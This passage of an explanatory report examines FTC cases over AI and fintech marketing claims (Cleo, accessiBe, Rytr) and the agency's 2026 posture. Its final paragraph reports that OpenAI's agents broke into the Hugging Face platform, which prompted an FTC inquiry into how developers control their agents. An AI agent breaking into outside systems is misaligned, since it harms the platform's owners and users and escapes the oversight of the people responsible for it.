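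Cleo's most obvious defence is that it said "up to" and its sign-up screen sometimes gave the real range, $20 to $100 for new customers. The FTC objected that this notice was in small, pale print and that some versions of the screen left it out. In an internal chat, an employee asked whether Cleo could disclose the amount before taking people's money, then joked about hiding in a bunker. The FTC also alleged that, until late 2023, customers who still owed an advance could not cancel their subscriptions.

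In March 2025 the FTC announced that Cleo had agreed to pay $17 million for refunds. The settlement would bar Cleo from misleading customers about amounts and fees, and would require it to get their informed consent before charging for a subscription and let them cancel easily. The announcement includes no reply from Cleo, and because of the settlement, no court would hear evidence on the allegations.

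NCLC (2026), a consumer-law organisation, has compiled government complaints against three other cash-advance apps, Brigit, Dave and MoneyLion. The FTC did not accuse Cleo of anything like the harassment by loan apps in Kenya and India.

### accessiBe's automatic repairs to websites

Many blind people browse with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. Screen readers work well only if the site's code correctly labels images, buttons and tables. The Israeli company accessiBe sells accessWidget, which a website owner installs with one line of code, for $490 a year or more. The company advertised that its AI would make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard, within 48 hours. It also advertised that the software would then rescan the site every day to keep it compliant.

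A website complies with WCAG only if every part meets all the relevant criteria, so a single unlabelled menu can make a claim of compliance false. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, manual tests found failures on sites in banking, medicine, education and other fields. A screen reader announced a picture of steak as "Brown bread on white ceramic plate" and a five-star rating as a "previous" button. On one reservation form, people using only a keyboard could not move from one month to the next.

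The strongest evidence came from accessiBe's own staff, who tested websites by hand and found errors on nearly all of them. The FTC also accused the company of paying for reviews that looked independent, including one that cost $1,900, and of asking some publishers to leave out the word "sponsored".

The complaint doesn't give the number of sites tested or the share that failed, but it didn't need to, because a few failures are enough to refute a claim about "any website". It also doesn't compare the sites before and after installation, so it cannot show whether the tool left blind visitors better or worse off. They might have gained from partial repairs. One commenter on the case argued instead that such products can add barriers and that website owners who rely on them put off repairs that would work. The FTC (2025) acknowledged this argument in its reply.

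The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 April 2025, required accessiBe to pay $1 million and will last at least 20 years. The company may no longer claim that its automated tools can make any website comply with WCAG or keep it compliant, unless it holds "competent and reliable evidence" that the claim is true. The same condition applies to any claim about the tools' benefits or performance. The company must also keep records of tests that cast doubt on its claims, which should make it harder to advertise only the good results.

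accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the settlement, but it disputed them in public. In accessiBe's *Making the internet more accessible for everyone*, the company said that it had settled to avoid a long legal process. It described the FTC's information as outdated, mostly from 2019 to 2022, and the testing as possibly flawed, and said that it and outside experts could not reproduce many of the errors. Websites and software change, so this is plausible, but it does not explain the errors that accessiBe's own testers had found.

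The company added that no customer had lost a court case because the widget failed to make a site accessible. The law firm Fredrikson reports that scores of the company's customers have faced lawsuits over inaccessible websites, and a business can spend a lot on a lawsuit even if it doesn't lose.

### Terms of service and working technology

Cleo's claim was about the terms of a service, so the FTC could check it against the company's own records of who got how much. accessiBe's claim was about whether a technology works for the people it is supposed to help, and testing that took skilled people and a standard for judging each site. WCAG already provided that standard, but no equally detailed one exists for an app that "improves financial health" or a tutor that "transforms learning". A regulator would first have to decide what those phrases mean and which studies could support the claims.

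Neither case addressed whether anyone ended up better off. The FTC did not ask whether a $45 advance prevented a worse problem, such as an unpaid electricity bill, and did not need to, because the advertised amount was wrong either way.

The two cases also differ in who bought the product. Cleo sold directly to people short of cash, so its refunds would go to the people its ads had misled. accessiBe's customers were website owners, and only they qualify for any refunds, so disabled visitors who could not book a table or read a price get nothing. The owners may get little too, since accessiBe's home page once claimed that 167,743 businesses trusted it, and $1 million split among that many would be about $6 each. Some commenters asked for a larger payment or for recognition of wider harms, but the FTC left the order unchanged.

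### What this check misses

The FTC acts after companies have begun selling their products, often years after. accessiBe began making its claims in 2019, and in *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*, the accessibility specialist Roselli (2025) described tracking them since 2020. In November 2022 the FTC told the company what it was investigating, and it issued the final order more than two years later. Cleo advertised $250 advances for about two years before the settlement. The FTC also usually asks for evidence in private, so the public cannot tell which claims the agency has examined and accepted and which it has never examined.

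Advertising law covers both false statements and claims with weak evidence, but weak evidence is harder to challenge. The two complaints allege that the claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and in each case the company's own records contradicted its advertising. By contrast, Upstart had run the comparison behind its claim of a 27% rise in approvals, and Doctronic had a study behind its 99% figure, though not a study of renewals. To challenge claims like these, the FTC would have to show that customers reasonably took them to mean more than the studies had tested, and then argue about study design. The private monitorship of Upstart examined the company's model in much more depth, but only because Upstart had agreed to it.

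Advertising law mostly doesn't cover claims made to legislators and regulators. The substantiation rule protects people who rely on advertising, and US law gives companies wide freedom to lobby the government, even with poor evidence. Doctronic made its access claim in a proposal to a state office, and Upstart reported its figures to the CFPB. The FTC can ask for proof if a company repeats the same claim in an ad, but by then the state may already have granted the waiver.

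### The FTC's stance in late 2026

The FTC continued to pursue cases about exaggerated AI claims after the administration changed in January 2025. According to the FTC, all five commissioners had voted for the accessiBe settlement earlier that month, including Andrew Ferguson, who wrote a concurring statement and now chairs the agency. Under Ferguson, the FTC finalized the accessiBe order and brought the Cleo case.

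The FTC has become less willing to restrict a tool because people might misuse it. In December 2024 it banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering a service that generates customer reviews, out of concern that subscribers would post fake ones. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The agency set aside the Rytr order entirely in December 2025, with the company's consent. This was the first FTC action to carry out the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

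The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives mainly legal reasons for setting aside the order against Rytr. A company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive if it supplies deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC concluded that none of these applied to Rytr. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the original complaint did not allege that anyone had published them.

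The original complaint also alleged that Rytr's service was unfair. Unlike a substantiation claim, an unfairness claim requires proof that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC later found that the complaint had not shown such an injury or that the harm outweighed the benefits. It concluded that an order unsupported by a violation burdened innovation without protecting anyone.

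The legal argument is strong, because the complaint did not identify a single published fake review. The argument about benefits is weaker. The FTC criticised its earlier complaint for claiming without evidence that the service had little legitimate use, but it offered no evidence for its own claim that "consumers benefit from the invention and availability of new tools". It did not have to prove this, since the law requires the FTC to show that a practice is unfair. Still, companies seeking lighter rules often make the same general claim, and regulators who make it should face the same scrutiny.

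The FTC's decision to set aside the Rytr order does not change the substantiation rule, because the case was about what customers might do with the tool, not what Rytr had promised. The FTC wrote that it would still pursue companies that deceive people about what their AI can do, citing its January 2025 order against DoNotPay. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects the agency to require evidence of consumer harm before it uses its power over unfair practices (*In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*). If so, the FTC will probably act later against products that cause harm but are not falsely advertised.

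In July 2026 the FTC proposed a new use of its power to police deception. Under the proposal, companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states could be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) reports that the risk arises when a company doesn't clearly disclose the changes. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal and concentrate on protecting consumers. The group objected in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth".

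The FTC took a harder tone towards AI developers in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson said that the country did not yet need new laws, but that existing laws make companies responsible for what their agents do. News organisations then reported that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR. It reportedly concerns how they control their agents and handle consumers' data, not the benefits they claim for their products.
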